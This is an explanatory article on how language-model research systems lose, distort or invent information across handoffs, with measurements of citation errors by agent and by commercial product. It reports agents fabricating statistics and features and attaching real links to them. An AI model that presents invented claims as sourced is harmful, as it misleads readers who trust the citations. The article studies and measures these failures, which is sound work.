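# How language models fail when they combine several sources or steps: contradictions and unsupported claims

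## What it means to combine sources and steps, and how it fails

Large language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to write responses to text. People often use them to merge sources or to work in steps. In merging, a model receives several sources (documents or messages from outside the system) and writes a single text from them, such as an answer to a medical question based on five studies. In working in steps, the output of each step becomes the input of a later one. For example, a model might take notes on a document, write a draft from the notes and then shorten the draft. Passing text from one step to the next is called a handoff.

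Merging sources is hard because they disagree, and the model has to report the disagreement, settle it or hide it. Working in stages also causes problems because information gets lost, and a later stage usually can't recover it if it receives only the text passed to it. Many current products merge sources and work in stages at the same time.

### The parts of a deep research system

A deep research system plans searches, reads many pages and writes a long report with citations. *SurveyWeave* (2026), a paper on writing academic surveys automatically, names commercial examples from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Such systems usually divide the work among agents, each a language model with a role and some tools, such as a search engine or a place to save notes.

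*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares three open-source systems and finds the same basic roles in all of them. A search engine fetches pages. A searcher condenses them into short summaries or snippets copied word for word. A researcher uses the searcher's output to write notes with citations. An orchestrator directs the others and assembles the final report. One system adds a planner that writes an outline, and another adds a reporter that drafts the chapters one at a time.

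The orchestrator sends the other agents instructions as text, and they send back summaries, notes and citation markers. In AI-Q, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia, the orchestrator works from the researchers' notes, the plan and a list of page titles and addresses, but normally not the pages themselves. Hirsch and colleagues liken this to the game of telephone. The comparison applies to citations as well as content, because a rewrite can drop a citation marker like any other text. In MS-Agent, another system they discuss, the agents cite each other's internal notes by number, and some of those numbers ended up in finished reports, where they meant nothing to readers.

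Other designs handle citations differently. Anthropic's engineering account *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that has several subagents search in parallel and collects their condensed findings. A separate citation agent then uses the documents and the report to decide where citations belong. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), an aggregator merges the extracts of several readers into a "mini-report", and a writer later turns the identifiers in it into a bibliography. The choice probably matters, because a citation marker passed along with its sentence can be lost between steps. Adding citations at the end avoids that loss, but the agent may cite a page that covers the same subject without supporting the sentence.

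Some systems finish by having an agent review the draft. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that this agent often works from the same evidence as the writing agent, so it can check whether the draft matches the evidence but not whether the evidence is correct.

### Claims, support and truth

A claim is a single statement that a reader can check on its own, and one sentence may contain several. A text supports a claim if a careful reader would accept that the claim follows from it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) made this a practical test by putting "According to the cited webpages" in front of the sentence and asking whether an ordinary listener would agree.

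Two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true. A claim is unsupported if the sources give no basis for it, even if they don't rule it out. For example, if a news report describes a fire without giving a cause, a summary that attributes the fire to arson makes an unsupported claim. If the report had attributed the fire to a faulty cable, the same summary would contradict it.

Support is also different from truth. A text is faithful if its input supports it, even if the input is wrong. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of a news article about a London mayoral election that never mentioned the year. One model's summary added "2016", which was correct but not supported by the article. Such correct additions were rare at the time, and more than 90 percent of the material that the 2020 models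 added from outside their source articles was wrong. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a passage states that water has a smell and the model writes that water is odorless, which is true but contradicts the passage.

Researchers who write about summaries and research reports usually use "hallucination" to mean content that the model's input does not support. Others use it to mean false content. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) uses the notation $R \models c$ to mean that a reference text $R$ gives enough evidence for a claim $c$. The faithfulness rule counts an answer as a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support ($R \not\models c$). The factual rule counts it as one only if some claim contradicts the reference ($R \models \neg c$) or is a specific factual statement that is false. A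 correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore a hallucination under the faithfulness rule but not under the factual rule.

Faithfulness is normally the right standard for a text that merges sources, because the reader is relying on those sources. But a system can meet it while repeating a source's false claims.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues defined two measures that most later work uses in some form:

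$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{sentences that their citations fully support}}{\text{sentences that need a citation}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their sentence}}{\text{all citations given}}$$

A citation that supports only half of a sentence counts toward precision only if another citation supports the other half.

Take an invented answer of ten sentences:

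| Sentences | Citations | Supported sentences | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a preview and a transition) | none needed | left out | – |
| 3 | one each, full support | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 1 | two: one full support, one irrelevant | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 1 | two, each covering half | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 1 | one, covering half | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| 1 | one, irrelevant | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| 1 | none | 0 | – |

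Recall is 5/8, or about 63 percent, and precision is 6/9, or about 67 percent. Either number alone is easy to inflate. A system could get excellent recall by citing a huge number of pages after every sentence, or perfect precision by giving a single good citation in a long report.

Studies differ on which sentences "need" a citation, and therefore on the denominator of recall. Liu and colleagues required a citation for every statement about the outside world, however obvious. Hirsch and colleagues used a test that exempts previews, transitions, summaries and anything inferred from earlier sentences. Exempting inferences is reasonable when they are sound, but it can also leave unsound ones out of the count.

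### Model judges

A long report may contain hundreds of citations, and someone has to check whether each one supports its sentence. Researchers often use a model judge for this, which is a language model that grades another model's output. The judge also makes mistakes, so its score is of little use until the researchers report how often it agrees with people. Hirsch and colleagues compared their automated method with human verdicts on 50 sentences. The two matched on 76 percent of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people judging the same sentences separately reached a kappa of 0.71.

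*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect judge's raw score is generally biased, because its mistakes do not simply cancel out. Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of supported sentences and rejects 80 percent of unsupported ones. A report in which 60 percent of sentences are supported will score 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 65 percent, and one in which 90 percent are supported will score 87.5 percent. The score is too high for the weaker report and too low for the stronger one, so the gap between them shrinks. Correcting this bias requires examples that both people and the judge have graded.

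A model judge's agreement with people also depends on the question being judged and on who the people are. When Valjakka and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge 300 answers by the faithfulness rule, its kappa with people judging factual correctness was 0.31. With instructions that matched the people's task, it was 0.78. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's ratings of 1,600 summaries with those of two human panels. The average correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did.

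### An invented example

In this invented example, a system has to write a paragraph about a new water filter plant in the town of Ellerby, and it finds three sources. According to the town's website (A), the plant went into service in March 2021. According to a local newspaper (B), it went into service in September 2021, after a delay. The third source (C), a study of 40 households, reported less stomach illness from June 2021 onward. According to the study, the plant may have contributed, but a dry summer could also explain the change.

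| Stage | Opening date | Illness |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, by three researchers | "In service since March 2021 (A)." / "In service since September 2021 (B)." | "Less stomach illness from June 2021; the plant may have contributed (C)." |
| Draft, in separate sections | History: "The plant went into service in March 2021 (A)." Costs: "The plant has run since September 2021 (B)." | Health: "Households reported less stomach illness from June 2021 (C). The plant contributed to this (C)." |

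The orchestrator then condenses the draft into one paragraph:

> The plant went into service in March 2021 (A). Households reported less stomach illness from June 2021. The plant therefore caused the improvement (C). Since it started up in September 2021 (B), it has also saved the town money.

The paragraph gives conflicting dates. Both researchers who noted a date recorded it accurately from their pages. The conflict first became visible when one agent received both notes, and that agent put them in different sections.

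The final text leaves out the citation that the draft gave for the second sentence. The sentence still describes the study accurately, but readers can't check it against the source.

The third sentence is an invalid inference, produced by three edits that each look minor. The notes left out the dry summer, the draft dropped "may have", and the final text turned a contribution into the cause. The date conflict weakens the inference further, because if the newspaper is right, illness began to fall three months before the plant was running.

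No source mentions saving money, so that claim is unsupported. The model added it at the last step, perhaps because paragraphs about public investments often end with a claim like that.

Only the first of the paragraph's four sentences is fully supported, so citation recall is 1/4. One of the three citations counts, so citation precision is 1/3. If the test exempts inferences, the third sentence is excluded and recall rises to 1/3, although that sentence is arguably the most misleading one in the paragraph. Neither measure reflects the contradiction. If the last sentence had given only the September date, with its citation, both dates would have counted as well supported.

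### A simple model of accumulating error

In the example, a finding lost part of its meaning at each handoff. For the simplest estimate of how much survives, we can assume that each stage keeps a claim intact with the same probability $p$, independently of the other stages. The claim then survives $n$ stages intact with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.97$, that is about 0.83 after 6 stages and 0.54 after 20.

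In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the chain length at which success falls to a chosen level $s$, which is roughly $\ln s / \ln p$. For a 50% chance of success, a chain can have about 23 stages at a rate of 0.97 and about 69 at 0.99. A gain of two percentage points per stage triples the length, so small differences between models can matter a great deal in long processes.

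The formula depends on three doubtful assumptions: the stages err independently, the error rate stays constant, and nothing repairs a mistake.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that, unless errors at different stages are assumed to be independent, the chance of getting through every stage can lie anywhere between 1 minus the sum of the error rates and the success rate of the weakest stage. For 20 stages that each succeed at a rate of 0.97, the range is 0.40 to 0.97. The high end applies if the same few fragile claims are at risk at every stage and the rest are safe throughout. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested the independence assumption with 19 models on chains of 20 software tasks. Success was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the single-task rates, which is what independence would predict. Part of that gap probably comes from the grading, which checks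 only the end result and the earlier steps it depends on, so a chain can pass even if other steps failed.

The error rate per step is not always constant. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum of numbers that they looked up in a supplied list. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but accuracy per step fell as the task went on. It fell further when the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier steps, so earlier errors seemed to make later ones more likely. The planted errors did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering.

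Multi-agent systems do not always correct an error when they could. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of such systems. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. The sample contains only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes.

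*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, concludes that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", meaning a baseline to compare measurements with. Under the alternative that the survey favors, runs tend to end either well or very badly, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. In that case, a survival rate of 0.83 might be the average of five reports that kept every claim and one that kept none.

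## Tracing errors through research systems, agent by agent

A developer who wants to raise a system's citation recall needs to know which agent caused the unsupported sentences, but the finished report doesn't show this. The orchestrator may have invented a claim or copied one that a researcher agent invented.

Hirsch and colleagues test agents the way programmers test software. They first test each agent alone by comparing its output with the text it received. Then they use the same test to trace bad sentences in the final report back to the agent that introduced them. Comparing an agent only with its own inputs also avoids having to search what may be hundreds of full web pages for every sentence.

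### Testing one agent against its own inputs

In this test, whatever an earlier agent wrote counts as true, and its citations count as correct. The agent being tested must write only what its inputs support and carry over the matching citations. It may not use uncited statements from its inputs.

A model judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, checks one sentence at a time in five steps:

1. It copies out every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence, including passages that support only part of it. If all of them together don't fully support the sentence, the verdict is *hallucination*.
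2. It works out which citations belong to each passage. A citation may stand in a neighboring sentence.
3. It removes the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the verdict is *uncited input reliance*.
4. It works out which citations belong to the sentence itself. If there are none, the verdict is *uncited output*.
5. It keeps only those passages whose citations all appear among the sentence's own. If these no longer support the sentence, the verdict is *insufficient citations*. Otherwise the sentence is correct.

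The test ends at the first failure, so a sentence that is partly invented and also lacks a citation counts only as a hallucination. To keep the judge from inventing evidence, a program checks that the passages the judge copied appear word for word in the inputs. If they don't, the judge tries again, up to five times. If it still fails, the researchers discard the sentence.

AI-Q, the Nvidia system, produced all four kinds of error. In one case, a researcher noted that Berkshire Hathaway expected to keep most of its major holdings regardless of their price, and linked to the company's 1992 shareholder letter. The orchestrator paraphrased the note but dropped the link, an error classed as uncited output. The orchestrator also described how a model's attention patterns can help explain its investment decisions. This was classed as uncited input reliance because part of the description came from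 a researcher's text that had no citation. A sentence about how long central banks hold different parts of their reserves had insufficient citations because it cited one World Bank document, while the researcher's note had cited another.

The hallucination example is less clear-cut. The orchestrator described a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for safer food, and two parts of the description were not in anything it had received. Some of those points do appear in the cited article, and the model probably learned them in training. A reader who followed the link might find the sentence well supported, but the orchestrator happened to be right about something its inputs didn't support.

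The judge tests snippets differently, by checking whether the whole source page supports them. A passage copied word for word can't contain invented words, but it can still mislead if the missing context changes its meaning.

### Following a bad sentence back to its origin

The search begins with the sentences in the final report that fail the ordinary citation recall test, which compares them with the full source pages. For each sentence, the judge first tests the orchestrator. If the orchestrator fails, the error is attributed to it and the search stops. If it passes, the judge runs the same test on the agents that wrote the passages remaining after step 5. The search continues in this way until an agent fails or it reaches a raw page.

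One traced error concerned the US Space Force's new office for programs in the region between the Earth and the Moon. A search tool summarized several pages about the office and added a claim that none of them contained, that the office's tracking data would go into joint databases for military and civilian users. A researcher agent repeated the claim with the links the search tool had supplied, and the orchestrator condensed the researcher's notes and kept the links. Both agents passed their own tests, but the invented claim still reached the reader with links to real articles.

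In a second trail, a researcher made up a scheduling feature for Google's Kubernetes service, including its command-line options, and cited Google's real documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague phrase about scheduled limits, which made the invention harder to spot. The notes supported the phrase, so the orchestrator passed again. A check on the last handoff alone would have approved both sentences.

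### The tasks and the human check

The three systems held the top three places among open-source entries on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. The benchmark has 100 research tasks from 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese, according to Nvidia's documentation. Elsewhere, Nvidia describes AI-Q as tuned for the benchmark. MS-Agent comes from the developer platform ModelScope. Lugoloobi's *TrajectoryKit* (2026) is a lightweight framework for running agents locally and uses a much smaller model than the other two.

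Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 English tasks and sampled up to 10 sentences from each agent on each task. After they discarded sentences that need no citation, most agents had between 150 and 200 left. They did not test tables in the reports.

The judge's verdict matched the human one on 76 percent of 50 sentences. The researchers also compared the supporting passages that the judge and the annotators had picked out, because the backward search depends on those, and found agreement on 75 percent of the relevant sentences. That is decent agreement, but 50 sentences is a small sample, and the true rate for verdicts could plausibly lie between about 64 and 88 percent. All 50 came from AI-Q, so nobody has checked the judge against people on the other two systems. The instructions for the support test are also rather lenient, because they define full support as "most information in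 the statement", which leaves room for small invented details.

Small differences between agents therefore mean little. Large differences are harder to dismiss, because the judge found almost nothing wrong with some agents, so it evidently doesn't raise false alarms at a constant rate.

### Error rates by agent

| System | Agent and output | Model or service | Sampled | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
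| AI-Q | Searcher, snippets | Tavily search service | 189 | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries of several pages | Tavily search service | 192 | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 121 | 22.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 200 | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 193 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, snippets | GPT-5 nano | 110 | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries of one page | GPT-5 nano | 110 | 0.9% |
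| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 170 | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 190 | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 183 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 154 | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 200 | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 176 | 92.5% |

(AI-Q's planner doesn't cite by design, so its missing citations don't count as errors.)

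Agents that handle one page at a time make few errors. Snippets and single-page summaries have error rates between 0.9 and 6.4 percent, except with TrajectoryKit's small model, where the rate is 14.9 percent. AI-Q's search tool, which summarizes up to three pages at once, has an error rate of 62.0 percent.

The AI-Q figure alone isn't enough to conclude that merging pages causes the errors. AI-Q's summaries come from a commercial search service, so both the model and the number of pages differ from the MS-Agent case. TrajectoryKit is a better comparison because it uses the same model throughout. The model made errors in 14.9 percent of sentences when it summarized one page, 50.0 percent when it wrote research notes from several, and 92.5 percent when it assembled the report. Merging seems to be much harder than summarizing, at least for a small model.

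The kind of error also changes from agent to agent in AI-Q and MS-Agent. Hallucinations make up 79 percent of errors by AI-Q's researcher but only 31 percent of those by its orchestrator. In MS-Agent, they make up 92 percent of the researcher's errors, 78 percent of the reporter's and none of the orchestrator's. There is no such shift in TrajectoryKit, where most errors at each stage are hallucinations.

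Hirsch and colleagues suspect that model strength explains this pattern. AI-Q and MS-Agent give their strongest models to the orchestrator and weaker ones to the agents that feed it, while TrajectoryKit uses a weak model throughout. The explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that they did not control for model capability. A proper test would run one system several times, changing only the model in a single role. Weak models in some roles can't fully explain how errors build up, since unsupported details also accumulated in a controlled five-stage relay that used the same model at every stage, reported in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026).

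### Why the orchestrator gets most of the blame

Overall citation recall was 58.7 percent for AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit. Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7 percent of AI-Q's errors (200 of about 236) to its orchestrator and only 14.8 percent to its researcher, even though the researcher had the higher error rate (70.8 percent, compared with 30.9 percent for the orchestrator).

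Part of the answer is that the percentages have different bases. The orchestrator writes every sentence of the final report, so a 30.9 percent error rate means about 31 of every 100 final sentences contain an orchestrator error. About 41 of every 100 fail the recall test. Orchestrator errors could account for roughly three quarters of those failures, which is not far from 84.7 percent. This is only a rough check, because a sentence can have several errors, and some sentences that fail the orchestrator's own test still pass the final one. The Japanese food study may be such a case. The same arithmetic works badly for MS-Agent. Its orchestrator has an error rate of 16.8 percent but gets 52.6 percent of the blame in reports where more than 70 percent of sentences fail.

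The AI-Q researcher's small share needs more explaining. If the orchestrator used the researcher's sentences at random and every error survived, recall would be about 0.691 × 0.292, or 20 percent. Actual recall is almost three times as high. The orchestrator leaves some of the notes out of the report, and it may use more of the sounder parts. The researcher also works from snippets and search summaries. A detail missing from those counts against it even if the full page contains it, whereas the recall test uses the full page.

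The search procedure also shifts blame away from the researcher, because it works backward and stops at the first failing agent it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the procedure attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The same happens if the judge wrongly flags the orchestrator. The 84.7 percent is therefore best read as the share of errors in which the orchestrator made a mistake of its own, whether or not an earlier agent had already made one.

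Most of those mistakes concern citations. Of the AI-Q orchestrator's 200 errors, 48 percent were sentences without any citation and 30 percent were hallucinations. A developer can probably repair a missing citation, because the notes still contain the link. An invented claim with a real link is worse. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95 percent of the errors were hallucinations, all traced to the orchestrator. They often included precise statistics that the orchestrator had made up and attached to a real source.

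TrajectoryKit nevertheless scored about as well as MS-Agent on RACE, DeepResearch Bench's measure of report quality. RACE grades comprehensiveness, insight, readability and instruction-following, while a separate measure checks citations. A precise number with a link probably makes a report look more thorough, so a developer who optimizes for RACE alone has little reason to remove it.

### Two remedies for AI-Q

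Based on the error rates, Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple changes to AI-Q, each separately on all 50 English tasks. AI-Q's researcher agents normally send the orchestrator a note, with raw snippets from the cited pages at the end. The first change removes the note, which is the system's least reliable text, and keeps the snippets, which are its most reliable. The second adds a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use uncited information.

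| Version of AI-Q | Report quality (RACE) | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6 ± 0.4 | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 52.4 ± 0.7 | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 |
| Added instruction | 52.6 ± 0.6 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 |

(The figures after ± are standard errors.)

Each change raised recall by about five percentage points without hurting report quality. Hirsch and colleagues call the gain substantial, which seems too strong because it is about the size of the standard errors. If we treat the runs as independent, the snippets improved recall by 5.2 points with a standard error of about 5.7. All three versions worked on the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might give a smaller standard error, but the averages in the table don't allow one. The unchanged system's recall was 58.7 percent on the first 20 tasks and 64.5 percent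 on all 50, a bigger difference than either change made.

Even the best-supported gain, a 6.5-point rise in citation precision with snippets, has a standard error of about 3.6 points and falls slightly short of the usual threshold for significance.

The added instruction changed which errors the orchestrator made. Sentences without a citation fell from 48 to 13 percent of its errors. All citation-related errors fell only from 70 to 60 percent, so the share of other citation problems (relying on uncited input, or giving too few citations) grew from about 22 to 47 percent. Some growth in that share was inevitable once the largest category shrank, but these problems also grew relative to hallucinations. Perhaps the model now adds a citation where it used to leave one out, but the citation doesn't always cover the whole sentence.

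The researcher's share of the blame rose from 14.8 to 23.0 percent. The same arithmetic effect may explain the increase, but the orchestrator's mistakes may also have been hiding some of the researcher's.

The main argument for these remedies is that a developer loses little by trying either one. The experiment can't establish that recall improves by five points, and nobody has reported results from using both remedies together. Even with them, about 30 percent of the sentences that need a citation still lack adequate support.

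### Rebuilding the logs of commercial agents

Tracing errors agent by agent requires a complete record of what each agent received and wrote. Open-source systems can provide one, but commercial products usually show only a running commentary on their web pages. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) worked from that commentary in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*. They built DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 tasks, and used it to test the research agents of Google (Gemini), OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok, plus an open-source agent from Salesforce.

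Their software reads the web page of a finished session and sorts its reasoning and links into rounds. Each round has a plan, a search and a summary, and the final report counts as the last summary. A language model then splits the user's question into separate requirements, the plans into single actions and the summaries into single claims. For instance, a sentence about a job that a company offers in two cities becomes one claim for each city. A second pass checks the splitting. The researchers did not assess the search step because an outside search engine performs it. Grok's page showed no intermediate reasoning, so they could assess only its reports and links.

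Any such reconstruction is limited to what the provider chooses to display, and the sorting and splitting can introduce errors. In a later version of the paper, two annotators checked 20 sessions by hand in three rounds, and the researchers revised their prompts after each round. The share of items with a discrepancy fell from 71 percent in the first round to 4 percent in the last. If all three rounds used the same sessions, as the description suggests, the share would probably be higher than 4 percent in new sessions.

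Zhan and colleagues sort errors with a scheme that they call the PIES taxonomy. It separates planning from summarization, and explicit errors (something wrong is present) from implicit ones (something necessary is missing):

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A step that is off the subject, repeats earlier work or builds on an earlier false claim | A requirement of the user that no step addresses |
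| Summarization | A claim that no retrieved page supports, or that cites the wrong page | Relevant retrieved material that the summary ignores |

They call all four "hallucination", which is much broader than the usual meaning. An agent that searches twice for the same thing, for example, wastes effort but doesn't invent anything.

The software checks each claim in the final report against the pages it cites, then, if those don't support it, against everything else the agent retrieved. If it finds support there, it classes the claim as a misattribution; otherwise, it classes it as a fabrication. Unsupported claims from the intermediate summaries can still pass if they follow from earlier claims that passed, because agents also write reflections that no web page would contain. On two standard collections of claims with known answers, this method was right about 95 percent of the time for general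 facts and more than 85 percent for scientific ones.

Three of the four scores are simple ratios, such as the share of claims that are fabricated or misattributed. The score for ignored material is more complicated. The software groups the retrieved passages by topic and ranks the groups by relevance to the question. Each ignored group $c$ receives a penalty

$$P_c = \frac{S_c \times N_c}{R_c}$$

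where $S_c$ is the number of passages in the group, $R_c$ is its rank (1 is the most relevant) and $N_c$ is the number of lower-ranked groups that the agent did use. Suppose an agent ignores a group of three passages at rank 2 and uses four less relevant groups. The penalty is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. The sum of the penalties, divided by the approximate worst case, gives a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that the agent ignored 30 percent of the material.

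| Agent | Fabricated or misattributed claims | Ignored material (score) | Faulty planning steps | Neglected requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 21.7% | 0.28 | 1.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenAI | 22.1% | 0.31 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Perplexity | 22.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.7% |
| Qwen | 23.1% | 0.24 | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| Grok | 27.4% | 0.48 | – | – |
| Salesforce | 32.3% | 0.10 | 2.9% | 28.8% |

Fewer than 5 percent of the steps the agents planned were faulty, but four of the five agents with visible plans neglected between a tenth and almost a third of the user's requirements. An agent looking for full-time jobs might run sensible searches without ever checking whether the jobs are full-time. Nearly all of Gemini's faulty steps were reasonable in themselves but relied on a claim it had made up earlier.

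In every system, more than a fifth of the claims lacked proper support. The errors by OpenAI's agent and Grok were mostly fabrications, with about 15 percent of claims unsupported by anything they had retrieved. The Salesforce agent more often cited the wrong page, which it did for over 20 percent of its claims.

These rates come from 100 tasks that the researchers chose for their difficulty. Of these, 75 are the tasks from a larger pool on which Gemini's agent hallucinated most, and the other 25 are questions that the researchers altered so that they have no answer. Selecting tasks by Gemini's errors is a reasonable way to collect hard cases, but it puts Gemini at a disadvantage in the comparison. The later version of the paper used two open-source agents for the selection instead.

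The average of the four scores is also a poor guide to usefulness. Qwen had the best average, at 0.149, but it answered none of the 25 short questions that have an answer. It gave the right response to 72 percent of the questions without an answer because it often reported finding nothing, which also gave it fewer chances to make something up. OpenAI's agent was right on 28 percent of each kind.

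### Do errors start early or late?

To study how errors spread, Zhan and colleagues drew a graph for each session, with an arrow from one faulty claim or action to another if the second seemed to depend on the first. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57 percent of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the session. The Salesforce agent did better at the start, and more than 40 percent of its errors occurred in the last third. Too little of the other three agents' work was visible for this analysis.

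The early peak is partly a result of the method, because an error counts as a source only if later errors follow from it, and an error near the end has few later steps to affect. The arrows are also uncertain, because the software links two false claims if the first strongly implies the second, but both might come from the same misleading page.

Early errors may last, though, because the agents drew most of their material from the first rounds of searching. In the last third, they ignored the most relevant material even though their searches were returning better pages, so they were unlikely to use new evidence to correct an early mistake.

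The later version of the paper also includes a controlled test, which is missing for AI-Q. The researchers changed only the model inside the Salesforce agent, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and repeated 20 tasks. The share of errors that occurred late fell only from 43.4 to 42.7 percent, so the timing of errors in that agent seems to depend more on how its steps fit together than on the model. Hirsch and colleagues lean toward the model as the explanation for what kind of errors occur, and both explanations could be right.

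The larger disagreement is about where errors begin. Hirsch and colleagues attribute them mostly to the last agent, while Zhan and colleagues find an early peak in two of the three systems they traced. Much of the disagreement comes from the direction of the search. Hirsch's method works backward and stops at the most recent mistake, while Zhan's follows every chain of errors to the earliest one. If a researcher agent invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the first method identifies the orchestrator as the source of the error and the second identifies the researcher. The methods also count different errors. A true claim that lacks a citation is one of the most common errors in AI-Q's reports, but the PIES taxonomy has no category for it.

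Studies that look for the earliest fault tend to find it early. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. It placed the start of the error a median of 18 percent of the way through the run, and the visible failure a median of 67 percent of the run after that. Human annotators had already marked a decisive mistake in 88 of these runs, and in 37 of those the model placed the start of the error before that mistake.

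*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a larger collection of 2,790 runs from two open-source frameworks with three models from 2025. Language models flagged possible errors, and human experts checked them against the logs. The experts confirmed an error in 67.7 percent of the runs, including 36.9 percent of those that ended with the right answer. In failed runs, the first error was especially likely to fall near the beginning or the end. Searching had a fairly low error rate. The rates for making decisions and writing the final answer were much higher, which fits what Hirsch and colleagues found for assembling text.

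Finding the first error is difficult even with the whole log available. Wang, Feng and colleagues picked 1,000 runs with clearly identifiable errors and asked models to locate them. Without special tools, four leading models found the first error in 10 to 16 percent of cases. The best method, which lists the agent's claims and tracks which later steps rely on each one, found it in 24 percent. No method got above 12 percent on the harder runs. These results are a good argument for testing one agent at a time, as Hirsch and colleagues do, because the judge then has much less to read and a narrower question to answer.

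Sometimes no agent causes the failure. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse, read files and write code. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter had shut down the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed one of the other agents for most of these failures.

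## Citations in commercial research tools and published reports

Tracing an error to one agent requires the system's logs. Someone who reads a finished report has only the text and its links, and can ask four questions about each citation:

- Did the cited page ever exist?
- Can a reader open it now?
- Is it about the same subject as the claim?
- Does it support the claim?

Checking a citation means asking whether the page exists, whether it can be opened, whether it is relevant to the claim, and whether it supports the claim. A page has to pass the earlier checks before it can pass the later ones, but a working link to a page on the right subject may still not support the claim. Software can mostly settle the first two questions, while the last two require a person or a model to read the page. Audits of commercial tools often mix the four, and several publish a single percentage under a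 name like "citation accuracy" or "factuality".

### Ways for a citation to fail

For *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) at the US bank JPMorganChase had four commercial research agents write stock analyses and checked the claims against the cited pages. They describe three failures that look alike to a reader who doesn't click the links.

In one case, an agent correctly put the value of the software company Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at about $35 billion, but the press release it linked to didn't exist. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it from any date. In another, the agent correctly said that Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares outstanding, but it linked to a real article about Amazon's earnings that didn't mention the number of shares.

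The remaining example concerns a UK competition case. The agent wrote that in February 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace and closed its investigation. The agent cited the CMA's official page on the case, *Investigation into Amazon’s Marketplace*. According to that page, the CMA accepted the commitments and closed the case on 3 November 2023.

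The wrong date may well come from the same page. In the entry for 5 February 2024, one sentence reports that the CMA has approved a trustee to monitor Amazon's compliance and that it accepted the commitments on 3 November 2023. The agent may have merged the two events, but confirming that would require its log.

The cited source exists, is accessible and is relevant. A check of whether it supports the sentence could still miss the error, because only the date is wrong. The rather lenient judge that Hirsch and colleagues used might have missed it. An investor who wants to know whether a regulatory risk was still open in December 2023 needs the correct date.

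*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "statement hallucinations", which misreport a real source, from "citation hallucinations", which invent one. In the paper's example of misreporting, OpenAI's deep research product credited "Kulkarni et al." with a training method for models that turn questions into database queries. The linked paper describes the method, but no Kulkarni is among its authors. A Kulkarni published on the same subject elsewhere, and Li and colleagues suspect that the model mixed up the two papers from memory.

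Their example of invention comes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro working with search tools. The model described a camera system for counting bus passengers and linked to a paper on ResearchGate, a site where academics share their work. The address had a number and a title in the usual format, but the page did not exist.

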